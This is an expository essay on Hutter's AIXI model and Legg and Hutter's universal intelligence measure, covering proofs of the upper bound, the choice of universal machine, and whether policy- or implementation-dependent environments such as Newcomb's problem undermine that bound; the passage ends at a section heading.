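# Environments that reward an agent's internal structure, and whether they break AIXI's upper bound on intelligence

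## What AIXI is an upper bound on

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It learns about an unknown environment from experience and, at every step, picks the action with the highest expected reward. It calculates expected reward over a weighted mixture of all the environments that a computer program could produce, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. No real machine can run AIXI, but it serves as a theoretical limit because no agent scores higher on a well-known measure of intelligence called universal intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines this measure as an agent's average score over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, places AIXI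 at the far end of a scale that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence.

An objection to this is that AIXI stands outside its environments, which react only to its actions. When a program runs on a computer inside the world it acts on, another program may predict its choices, somebody may read its source code, and its electricity costs money. Such a program might outperform AIXI in these surroundings. Whether that would break the bound depends on exactly what the bound says.

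### Actions, percepts and scores

The model consists of an agent and an environment that interact in cycles. In each cycle, the agent sends an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a player guesses whether two tossed coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads and earns a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess 1 every time, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, guessing 0 or 2 may be better, and a good player notices this after some rounds and switches.

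A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, for every possible history, including histories that never occur. Two agents can therefore behave identically for a whole lifetime and still have different policies. The environment's rule gives the probability of each next percept from only the history and the latest action. These probabilities cannot depend on what the agent would have done in some other situation, or on how it reached its decision. We call such an environment ordinary.

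The score of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$, written $V_\mu^\pi$, is its expected total reward there. The definition must specify how to count rewards over time, because which agent scores higher can depend on when counting stops. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first has 90 and the second 36, but the second is ahead from cycle 641 on. Many papers discount later rewards. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Either way, with suitable scaling, every score lies between 0 and 1.

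### Weighting by simplicity

There are infinitely many computable environments, so an average over them cannot give each the same weight. Legg and Hutter weight them by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a fixed universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long string without any pattern has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. A computable environment $\mu$ also has a complexity $K(\mu)$, and its weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

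The motive is Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, although there is a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that expects simple regularities should do well on the measure, and the weights see to it that it does. The universal intelligence of a policy is then

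$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi ,$$

where the sum runs over all computable environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue comes out very low. It has an excellent score in one rather complex environment, and a poor one in almost all the others, including trivially simple ones.

### AIXI and the proof of the bound

AIXI puts the same weights to use in making decisions. It treats every computable environment $\nu$ as a hypothesis about where it is, with prior weight $w_\nu$ (for instance $2^{-K(\nu)}$), and combines them into one universal mixture:

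$$\xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}).$$

Here $\nu(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})$ is the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. AIXI is, by definition, a policy that earns the highest expected reward in $\xi$. For an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles, Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines the action in cycle $k$ by a single formula. Write $h$ for a complete history of $m$ cycles, $R_k(h)$ for the sum of its rewards from cycle $k$ to the end, and $W(h)$ for the combined weight of all programs that fit it. The formula then reads

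$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} R_k(h)\, W(h) .$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. A program fits $h$ if it prints exactly the percepts in $h$ when the universal machine runs it on the actions in $h$. Each program of $n$ bits that fits adds $2^{-n}$ to $W(h)$. AIXI learns by eliminating programs that would have printed anything other than the percepts it has already received. The alternating sums and maxima form a planning tree, in which AIXI averages over what the environment might return, takes the best next action, averages again, and so on down to the last cycle.

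Why does this agent have the highest universal intelligence? Take a lifetime of $m$ cycles. Let $\pi(h)$ be the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in a complete history $h$, let $\nu(h)$ be the product of the probabilities that the environment gives to the percepts in $h$, and let $R(h)$ be the total reward in $h$. The history occurs with probability $\pi(h)\nu(h)$, so the score of $\pi$ in $\nu$ is the sum of $\pi(h)\nu(h)R(h)$ over all histories. Averaging over environments gives

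$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu \sum_h \pi(h)\,\nu(h)\,R(h) = \sum_h \pi(h) \Big(\sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(h)\Big) R(h) = \sum_h \pi(h)\,\xi(h)\,R(h) = V_\xi^\pi .$$

The weighted average of a policy's scores equals its score in the mixture. AIXI is by definition the best policy for the mixture, so no policy has a higher average. The same identity holds with discounted rewards and an infinite lifetime, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) builds it into its definition of the measure.

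The argument does not use the fact that the weights favour simplicity, or that the environments are computable. It would work for any list of ordinary environments and any weights. It does require the agent and the measure to share the same list and the same weights. (In its details the 2007 measure uses a slightly narrower class of environments than later versions of AIXI do, so the two have to be matched before the bound is exact.)

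The proof also requires the middle step, which moves $\pi(h)$ out of the sum over environments. This is valid because $\nu(h)$ does not contain $\pi$. If an environment depended directly on the policy, its factor would be $\nu(h,\pi)$, and the mixture would vary with the policy. A class of such environments might still have a best policy, but the proof would not show that this policy is AIXI.

### Losing in one environment

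An agent with the best average reward across environments need not be the best in any given environment. The smallest example has two environments. Environment A has weight 3/4 and gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. Environment B has weight 1/4 and reverses these rewards. The agent chooses once, without knowing which environment it is in.

| Policy | Score in A (weight 3/4) | Score in B (weight 1/4) | Weighted average |
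|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With these two hypotheses, an agent built like AIXI goes left. In B it earns nothing, while a specialist for B that always goes right earns the maximum reward. The specialist is still the worse agent overall, because it fails in the other environment, which has three quarters of the weight.

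Learning reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. Suppose the agent chooses ten times, with the same payoffs. The best policy goes left first, and if that pays nothing, the environment must be B, so it goes right from then on. It scores 10 in A and 9 in B, an average of 9.75. A policy that tries right first and switches if that fails scores 9 in A and 10 in B, an average of 9.25. The second policy still does better in B, by one point. If the first move were irreversible, as in an environment with traps, the agent could not recover in later rounds.

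Legg and Hutter accept that a more intelligent agent can do worse than a less intelligent one in a particular environment. In one of their examples, a questioner offers a player $10 notes one at a time, and the player gets each note by saying yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but this time the questioner shoots the player for saying yes. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern may say no and live. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. Genewein and colleagues say more generally that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every individual environment, and that a more specialised algorithm may do better on a particular set of benchmarks. They add that a fair comparison with a trained model would first give AIXI the same training data.

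Any policy that acts differently from AIXI after some history both can reach will beat AIXI in some computable environment. This follows from Leike and Hutter's proof that every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in one. Hutter had proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but the later result shows that this property does not distinguish AIXI from other policies. For the proof, suppose a challenger did at least as well as a policy $\pi$ everywhere and better somewhere. The two must then take different actions after some history that both can reach. An environment can replay the percepts of that history and then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the action of $\pi$, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment $\pi$ beats the challenger, so the challenger did not do at least as well everywhere.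 The environment needs to encode only one action of $\pi$, so it is computable even when $\pi$ is not.

Suppose $\pi$ is an agent that never acts and the challenger is AIXI. If AIXI ever acts, there is an ordinary computable environment in which the idle agent outscores it. This environment doesn't need to predict the agent or inspect its source code. Beating AIXI in one environment is therefore not enough to refute the bound.

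### The choice of machine

The weights depend on program lengths, which depend on the universal machine that runs the programs. This hardly matters for Kolmogorov complexity itself, because any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed translation program, so changing the machine shifts all complexities by at most a constant. Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the machine could reorder agents on their scale, but they expected little effect for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

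Leike and Hutter call their results on this point entirely negative. Their main device is a "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy $\pi$, however silly, they construct an environment that behaves exactly like the universal mixture as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives reward 0 forever after the first departure. They then choose a universal machine that gives this environment weight 1/2 and the old mixture weight $\varepsilon/2$, for some small $\varepsilon$. An AIXI built on that machine expects less than $\varepsilon$ from any departure, so it follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. Experience does not help, because the constructed environment and the old mixture predict the same percepts while the agent follows $\pi$.

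Three consequences follow for the measure:

- Some version of AIXI scores as close as one likes to the lowest possible universal intelligence, if the measure keeps the original machine.
- For any given AIXI there is a machine on which it scores at most $\varepsilon$ while the best policy scores at least $1-\varepsilon$.
- For any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a machine on which it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum.

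If the lifetime is finite, there is a machine on which all policies score the same. Its programs begin with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions, and the percepts no longer depend on the actions once we sum over all such strings.

The authors agree that these machines are unnatural, but it is hard to define "natural" in a way that excludes them. One could require that a suspect machine and a trusted one each be able to simulate the other with a short translation program. But a dogmatic machine can meet this requirement if its dogma is simple. Simulating the trusted machine on it takes only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, which is 10 bits for $\varepsilon = 1/1000$, and the translation in the other direction is also short. The requirement also assumes that we already have a machine we trust. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to single out natural machines by looking for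 a stationary distribution over machines that simulate one another, and found that none exists.

For pure prediction, where the agent's guesses do not affect what happens, *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that an average-case guarantee for learned universal predictors keeps its form when the machine changes. The constants can be large, however. If the complexities differ by up to $c$ bits, the weight of an environment can change by a factor of up to $4^c$, about a million for $c = 10$. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) also notes that the error bounds for universal prediction are finite but can be arbitrarily large on a particular sequence. An acting agent is worse off than a predictor because it may never see the evidence that would correct it, but extra exploration can fix this. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves that Thompson sampling,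 in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts on it for a while, converges to the optimal value in every environment of the class. However, a Thompson sampling agent is a different agent from AIXI, with a different guarantee, and it does not maximise $\Upsilon$.

A more basic objection is to using such weights at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports a measure that covers a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weighting.

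The bound still holds, but only relative to a choice of machine. AIXI scores highest when the same machine defines both the agent and the measure, whichever machine that is. Anyone assessing the objection about internal structure therefore has to keep the machine fixed throughout, because using different machines for the agent and the measure can make AIXI lose to almost any agent.

### AIXI cannot run

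AIXI is incomputable, because Kolmogorov complexity is, and it is hard even to approximate. A function is limit computable if some algorithm can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, even if there is no way to tell when it has settled. Hutter described AIXI as limit computable in 2012, but *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that its standard form is not, for two reasons. First, two actions may have exactly the same expected value, and determining that they are tied is difficult, even though the agent could take either. Second, with an infinite horizon, the usual definition of value counts only interactions that go on forever. A version of AIXI that accepts actions within $\varepsilon$ of the best and defines value recursively is limit computable.

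So no computable agent attains the upper bound, but computable agents come arbitrarily close to it. Leike and Hutter's paper on bad priors gives a simple proof, using a lookup table of what AIXI would do for the first $k$ cycles, with $k$ so large that the discounted rewards after that hardly count. The table is finite, so a program can contain it. Such a table exists for every $k$, although no general procedure will produce it.

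Hutter also described AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI that limits programs to length $l$ and computation time $t$ per cycle. The construction in his *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* considers every program within these limits as a possible policy. Each program has to output an action and an estimate of the future reward it will earn. Since a program could get its action chosen by printing an enormous estimate, AIXItl admits only programs for which there is a formal proof, up to a certain length, that they never overestimate their reward. In each cycle it runs the admitted programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. The reward it can justify is therefore at least as high as that of any admitted program, and its running time per cycle is about $2^l \cdot t$. This guarantee is weaker than the one for AIXI because it doesn't cover programs, however good, whose estimates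 can't be proved sound within the permitted length.

### Outside and inside the environment

The proof of the bound relied on environments that receive only the agent's actions as input. This fits an agent that is separate from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts such an agent, Alexei, with Emmy, who is part of her environment. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He doesn't need to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same parts, there may be copies of her elsewhere in it, and things in it can alter her. For Alexei, choosing means trying out inputs to a function. It is much less clear what choosing means for Emmy, because her choice is itself a fact about the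 world she is reasoning about.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes' separation of mind and matter, because its policy is fixed and nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite it. An agent modeled this way is a Cartesian agent. An embedded agent is part of its environment, which computes the agent along with everything else. AIXI could not be embedded in any environment it considers, since those are all computable and AIXI is not. It can handle environments that contain other agents, such as human beings, if a program could simulate them, but its hypotheses don't include an environment that contains a second AIXI.

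When the agent is part of the world, its environment can respond to more than its actions. A policy-dependent environment also responds to what the agent would do, or to its action probabilities. One formal version, the extended environment, takes the agent as an input and can simulate it. An implementation-dependent environment can even treat two programs with the same policy differently because of their code, running time or heat output.

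The claim under review is that some environments compute the agents inside them and reward those agents partly for their policy or implementation. Some embedded agents are said to earn more than AIXI in these environments, which would mean that AIXI is not an upper bound on intelligence. That conclusion does not follow from the scores alone. The bound is a theorem about the average over ordinary environments, so no result from outside that class can overturn it. To show that it is the wrong bound, one would have to average over a wider class with fixed weights and find AIXI behind there as well. A computable environment also cannot run AIXI to find out what it would do, so anyone who reports a score for AIXI in such an environment has to say how the environment obtained AIXI's policy, or which computable agent stood in for it.

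## First checks: what the reward depends on, and whether it targets one agent

Before working out any scores in a proposed counterexample to AIXI's bound, it is worth checking what the reward depends on, because the bound applies only to environments that respond to nothing but actions. It is also worth checking whether the environment singles out one agent for bad treatment, because every agent loses in some environment that targets it.

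### What the reward depends on

The table lists six things that a reward can depend on, with an example of each.

| What the reward depends on | Example | Kind of environment |
|---|---|---|
| Actions taken | The agent gets 10 dollars for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y | Ordinary |
| Action probabilities | The prize is in a box that the agent was unlikely to choose | Policy-dependent |
| Behaviour in situations that never arise | The agent gets a reward if it would press a button that it will never see | Policy-dependent |
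| The text of the program | The agent gets 10 dollars for choosing X, but only if its program picks whatever comes first in the alphabet | Implementation-dependent |
| Time, energy or heat | The agent pays a fee for each second of computation | Implementation-dependent |
| Changes to the program | A trading partner pays only agents that have rewritten part of their own code | Implementation-dependent |

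The bound covers the top row but need not cover the others. Suppose an environment responds to an agent's program as well as to the history. If the program is held fixed, percepts depend on the history alone, so each agent is in an ordinary environment. But agents with different programs may be in different ordinary environments, and the bound compares agents across the same ones. AIXI could therefore act as well as its information allows and still score less than an agent in an environment that gives more reward.

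*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) describes a problem in which the reward depends on the agent's action probabilities. The agent picks one of $n$ closed boxes. A predictor works out how likely the agent is to pick each box, then puts a prize of 1 in the first box whose probability is at most $1/n$ and leaves the others empty. Such a box always exists, because $n$ probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all be greater than $1/n$. So no agent wins with probability above $1/n$.

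With two boxes, an agent that picks box 1 with probability $p$ scores the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. An agent that always picks the same box scores 0, and an agent that tosses a fair coin scores 0.5. This could not happen in an ordinary environment. If the boxes contained rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ whatever the policy, the score would be

$$p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_2 .$$

This is linear in $p$, so always picking the better box does at least as well as any mixture. AIXI's formula relies on this when it selects a single best action at each step. Hoang notes that AIXI's framework rules out rewards that depend on the agent's action probabilities. Hoang considers this unrealistic for an embedded agent, since something in its environment could analyse the agent.

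### Policy or implementation

Replacing the agent's program with a different program that has the same policy distinguishes policy dependence from implementation dependence. If the replacement can change the reward, the environment is implementation-dependent.

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) builds this test into its definition of extended environments. In the paper's deterministic setting, an ordinary environment computes the next percept as $\mu(h)$, where $h$ is the history, and an extended environment computes it as $\mu(\pi, h)$, where $\pi$ is the agent's policy. An extended environment counts as computable only if some program can compute its percepts from the agent's code and gives the same answer for every code that computes $\pi$. The percepts can therefore depend on the agent's policy but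 not on how the code implements it.

One of the paper's examples does not fit this definition. The environment copies the agent, halves the copy's learning rate, which is the setting that controls how strongly new experience changes a learning program, and rewards the agent for acting as the copy would. A second program could have the same policy but keep its true learning rate as a constant in the code, so that the official setting does nothing. Halving the setting would not change how this program's copy acts, so the program would always earn the reward. The original program loses reward whenever its slower copy would act differently. Two programs with the same policy can therefore earn different scores, which makes the environment implementation-dependent.

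A predictor can also become implementation-dependent by accident. Suppose it runs the agent's program but stops after a million steps and counts the agent as failing if the program hasn't finished. A slow program can then fail even though a faster one with the same policy passes.

Heat is even harder to fit into AIXI's model. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) consider an agent that might overheat in an environment where some actions require more computation than others. They find it unclear how to represent this in a model that treats the agent's action as a single basic event, because such a model leaves out the transistors that produce the action. An ordinary environment has the same limitation.

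Rewards for changing one's own program raise a further difficulty, because AIXI can only output actions and so cannot change its program. The Precommitment game, in which a trading partner demands such a change, is a test case.

### Environments that single out one agent

For any program $p$, let $\mu_p$ be the environment that compares the player's program with $p$ and gives a reward of 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. In this environment, $p$ gets no reward and every other program gets the maximum, regardless of how good or bad the programs are.

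The same construction works against an embedded agent that is supposed to outperform AIXI. If that agent's program replaces $p$, the agent loses to every other agent. An environment in which AIXI loses therefore proves nothing special about AIXI. A counterexample has to show more, for instance that AIXI loses under a rule that nobody designed to target it.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that no decision theory does better than all others in every setting. Their own theory tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever something computes that procedure, including inside a predictor. They compare it with causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, and evidential decision theory, which favours the action that would be the best news. They grant that a mind reader could give a million dollars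 only to followers of evidential decision theory, and that their own theory would then lose.

An environment that punishes an agent for having code that matches one exact text is easy to escape. A programmer can add a comment to the code, which stops the punishment without changing the agent's policy. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a version that this trick does not defeat. Suppose somebody has a copy of Fiona, their name for an agent that follows functional decision theory, and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Fiona always loses this game, while agents that follow other theories might win.

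This game also shows that the two checks are independent. If Fiona is a computable agent, the environment can contain a copy of her, run it on the same history, and compare the copy's action with the player's. This environment responds only to the player's actions, so it is ordinary and AIXI's bound covers it, even though it targets Fiona. AIXI has no exact equivalent, because no program can contain a copy of AIXI. The closest is the environment from the proof about Pareto optimality, which contains just one of AIXI's actions and punishes that action forever.

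In Hoang's boxes, by contrast, the reward depends on the agent's policy but doesn't target any one agent. The predictor applies the same rule to every player, and no player can win more than $1/n$ of the time.

### How cheap it is to target a simple agent

Since an average over environments includes the punishing ones, their weights matter. A program for $\mu_p$ has to contain a description of $p$ and a fixed routine that compares two programs and pays out. If the routine takes $c$ bits, then

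$$K(\mu_p) \le K(p) + c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 2^{-K(\mu_p)} \ge 2^{-c}\, 2^{-K(p)} .$$

The punishing environment $\mu_p$ is at most a constant more complex than its target $p$. It is also at most a constant simpler, because given $\mu_p$, one can recover $p$ by trying every possible program until one earns 0, and this search takes a fixed number of bits to describe.

Suppose the routine takes 50 bits. If an agent has a complexity of 100 bits, the environment that punishes it has a weight of at least $2^{-150}$. For an agent of 1,000 bits, the guaranteed weight is only $2^{-1050}$, which is $2^{900}$ times smaller. A simple environment can still punish a complex agent as part of a group, such as all programs longer than 500 bits. But to punish that agent alone, the environment has to contain about as much information as the agent does.

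The agents theorists like to discuss have short definitions, so an environment that targets one of them can also have a short description. AIXItl, for example, is a fixed procedure plus two numbers, $l$ and $t$. Targeting a neural network with billions of trained parameters usually takes a much longer description, unless a short description of its training is enough to reproduce the network.

We can't tell from simplicity weighting whether simple agents lose on balance, because an environment that gives reward 1 to $p$ and 0 to every other agent is about as simple as $\mu_p$. Which of the two gets more weight depends on constants that vary with the choice of universal machine. Alexander and colleagues' own measure, an average over extended environments with weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$, also depends on this choice. They prove that on some machines, two agents that behave identically in every ordinary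 environment get different scores. They do this by choosing a machine that puts almost all the weight on one environment that distinguishes the two agents.

### Standards of fairness

Decision theorists have tried to exclude targeted environments by defining which problems are a fair test of an agent. Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. This definition allows predictors, such as the one in Newcomb's problem, which rewards people who will leave a smaller sum behind, whatever their reason. The problem would be unfair if the predictor scanned people's brains and punished followers of causal decision theory regardless of what they chose.

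The Alignment Forum's entry *fair problem class* uses a slightly different standard, under which payoffs may depend on an agent's choices and policies, but not directly on its algorithm. For example, it would be fair to pay an agent 10 dollars for choosing X, but unfair to pay it only if it chose X because of alphabetical order.

An environment can be fair by one of the two standards and unfair by the other. Suppose an environment pays people only if they would take both boxes in some other problem they will never face. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as unfair because it punishes an agent in one problem for what it would do in another. But if a policy covers every possible situation, the payoff depends only on the policy, so the environment is fair by the wider standard. The same conflict arises for many extended environments, which reward agents for what they would do after histories that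 never occur.

A stricter standard would allow payoffs to depend only on actions the agent actually takes, which is close to the limits within which AIXI's bound applies. The philosophers Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis leaned this way when they argued, around 1980, that problems like Newcomb's unfairly punish rational behaviour.

Such a standard is useful because it connects scores to decisions. If all agents that make the same decisions get the same payoffs, an agent with a low score could have scored higher by deciding differently. But when payoffs depend on the agent's program itself, the agent may have had no better decision available.

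But these standards exclude many of the disputed cases by definition. If only choices and policies may affect payoffs, then an environment that inspects source code or charges for electricity is unfair, and AIXI's losses there don't count. Yet people do read source code, and computation costs money. An argument that leaves out these effects of embedding can't show that AIXI is an upper bound for embedded agents.

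Yudkowsky and Soares answer part of this. They allow that somebody could punish an agent for its decision procedure, but deny that losing in such a case shows the procedure is bad at making decisions. A similar exchange appears in *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A critic had imagined a government that tortures everyone who believes in functional decision theory, which would make believers worse off. The reply is that one can imagine such a government for any decision theory.

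This is a good answer to deliberate punishment, but not to the price of electricity, which is the same for every program and isn't set with a particular decision procedure in mind. If AIXItl loses money because it runs an enormous number of programs in every cycle, the loss reflects something about AIXItl, even if all its choices were excellent. It therefore seems better to exclude only targeted environments and keep those that apply one general rule to every agent's implementation. The definition of fairness should not settle in advance whether a high electricity bill counts against an agent's intelligence.

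It is not always clear, though, whether a rule is general. A rule that gives no reward to any program that tries out all programs up to a given length doesn't name an agent, but it affects AIXItl and few others. Substituting another agent is a partial test. If an environment defeats AIXItl, and a trivial change of wording makes it defeat any other agent we choose, the result is not specific to AIXItl. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a similar test for the game with Fiona's copy. To compare her fairly with Carl, who follows causal decision theory, we should look at how Carl does when he has to act differently from a copy of himself. They say they don't know how to make such substitutions in general, and they have no formal definition of fairness.

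A more basic disagreement is whether payoffs measure rationality at all. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of functional decision theory, holds that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is rational even though people who do so end up poorer. If he is right, AIXI could earn less than another agent in a fair problem without making a mistake. The lower reward would still count against AIXI's universal intelligence, because Legg and Hutter's measure counts only rewards.

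### Substitutes for AIXI's code

Policy-dependent and implementation-dependent environments need some access to the agent. An embedded agent has a program that the environment can run or inspect, but AIXI is incomputable and has no such program. Alexander and colleagues define their measure only for computable agents, which keeps the mathematics simple, so AIXI has no score under their definition. They note that including incomputable agents would require machines with an oracle.

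A computable environment could contain a finite list of AIXI's actions, like the lookup table that approximates AIXI. But it would then respond to the list rather than to the agent, so any other agent in AIXI's place would face the same list.

Getting a score for AIXI requires a substitute. The most concrete is AIXItl, which has code, a running time and, on a physical machine, a heat output. This makes it the natural choice for environments that inspect programs or penalize computation. An environment that simulates AIXItl in full needs at least as much computing power as AIXItl. With programs of length $l = 100$ bits and a limit of $t = 1{,}000$ steps, AIXItl takes $2^l \cdot t \approx 10^{33}$ steps per cycle. A low score applies only to AIXItl, so to conclude anything about AIXI, one has to show that the loss persists however large $l$ and $t$ become.

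Another option is to give the environment an oracle, a device that answers questions no program can answer. A halting oracle, for example, determines whether any given program will ever stop. With a halting oracle, the environment can compute anything that is limit computable, including the version of AIXI that accepts actions within $\varepsilon$ of the best. It can then work out what the agent would do and respond to it.

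However, an environment with such an oracle may not be computable, and AIXI considers only computable environments. Realizability, the condition that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, can then fail. If AIXI loses, the cause may be that it lacked the right hypothesis rather than that the environment responded to its policy. One could add environments with oracles to AIXI's hypotheses, but the new agent would be harder to compute, and an environment would need a stronger oracle to predict it. The same problem recurs with each stronger oracle unless the oracle can also answer questions about machines that use it.

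A predictor can also learn from the agent's behaviour instead of using its code. Hoang analyses a predictor that uses a large amount of data about a player and the world to infer a probability $\omega$ that the player will make a certain choice. It then tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability $\omega$, and puts the prize in the box only if the coin comes up heads. Such a predictor does not need access to AIXI's formula and can be an ordinary computer program.

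Whether AIXI's bound applies to an environment with such a predictor depends on the predictor's data. If the predictor uses only the player's past actions and percepts, its prediction is a function of the history, so the environment is ordinary and the bound applies. AIXI can learn how its present actions change later predictions, as it learns any other consequence of its actions. Before the first action, this predictor has to make the same forecast for every agent, so it cannot reward one agent's policy over another's. If it also has a brain scan of the player or a copy of its source code, it can tell agents apart before they act, and the bound no longer covers the environment.

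## Environments that predict the agent's policy

A predictor that has read an agent's source code can respond to the agent before the agent acts. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if a very reliable predictor has already forecast that the player will take only that box ("one-boxing"), and nothing if it has forecast that the player will take both ("two-boxing").

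Each choice has a good argument for it. The predictor has already set up the boxes, so whatever the opaque box holds, a player gets 1,000 dollars more by taking both. But nearly everyone who takes only the opaque box leaves with a million dollars, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with 1,000.

### Causal and evidential answers

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, express the two arguments as formulas. Let $s$ be the hidden state of the world (here, whether the opaque box is full), $a$ the action and $e$ the outcome. Evidential and causal agents both choose the action with the highest expected payoff, but they calculate the probability of an outcome differently:

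$$P_{\text{evid}}(e) = \sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s \mid a), \qquad P_{\text{caus}}(e) = \sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s) .$$

An evidential agent treats the action it is considering as evidence about the box, so it uses $P(s \mid a)$. A causal agent uses $P(s)$, because taking a box can't change what is in it. Suppose the box is equally likely to be full or empty, and the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. The expected payoffs in dollars are then as follows.

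| Choice | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Both boxes | 11,000 | 501,000 |

So the evidential agent one-boxes and the causal agent two-boxes. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher evidential value when the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. Everitt and colleagues argue that similar problems are common because the predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance, as when an employer guesses whether an employee is trustworthy.

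According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 39 percent of 1,071 philosophers favoured taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31 percent favoured taking one. Among the 48 decision theorists in the survey, 73 percent favoured two boxes and 21 percent favoured one.

Evidential agents do worse in other problems, such as the toxoplasmosis problem. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and the agent has to decide whether to pet a kitten. Petting is pleasant and doesn't cause the infection, but it is evidence that the agent is infected. The evidential agent refuses and gains nothing by it, while the causal agent pets the kitten. Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much its followers earn, and conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

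A two-boxer can reject that standard, but the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that causal decision theorists must then accept that rational agents sometimes reject an act that is more desirable in the evidential sense. AIXI's bound depends only on the reward.

### Rewards that depend on action probabilities

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) defines a class of environments for studying such cases, called Newcomblike decision processes. Like the standard model of reinforcement learning, a Newcomblike decision process has states, actions, rewards and rules for moving between states, but the rewards and the next state may also depend directly on the agent's policy.

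The motivating example is a self-driving car. Once drivers know that a certain type of car is always careful, they cut in front of it, and careful driving loses some of its benefit. If the car instead chose at random each morning between a careful and an aggressive style, other drivers could not tell which it was using, and the careful days would probably go better.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and a full opaque box is worth 10. Let $p$ be the probability with which the agent one-boxes. The opaque box is full with the same probability $p$, whichever action the agent then happens to take. One-boxing therefore pays $10p$ on average, and two-boxing pays $5 + 10p$. The policy as a whole earns

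$$p \cdot 10p + (1-p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p .$$

At every value of $p$, two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing, but the total rises with $p$, from 5 for an agent that always two-boxes to 10 for one that always one-boxes. An agent that compares actions while holding its policy fixed makes the wrong choice, because changing the policy changes what both actions yield. Two online essays by Cole Wyeth, who has also written with Hutter on AIXI's embeddedness, use this distinction. *action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* separates finding the best action from finding the best policy, and *what makes a theory of intelligence useful* assigns to policy theory the environments that may read the policy directly.

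### What learning agents settle on

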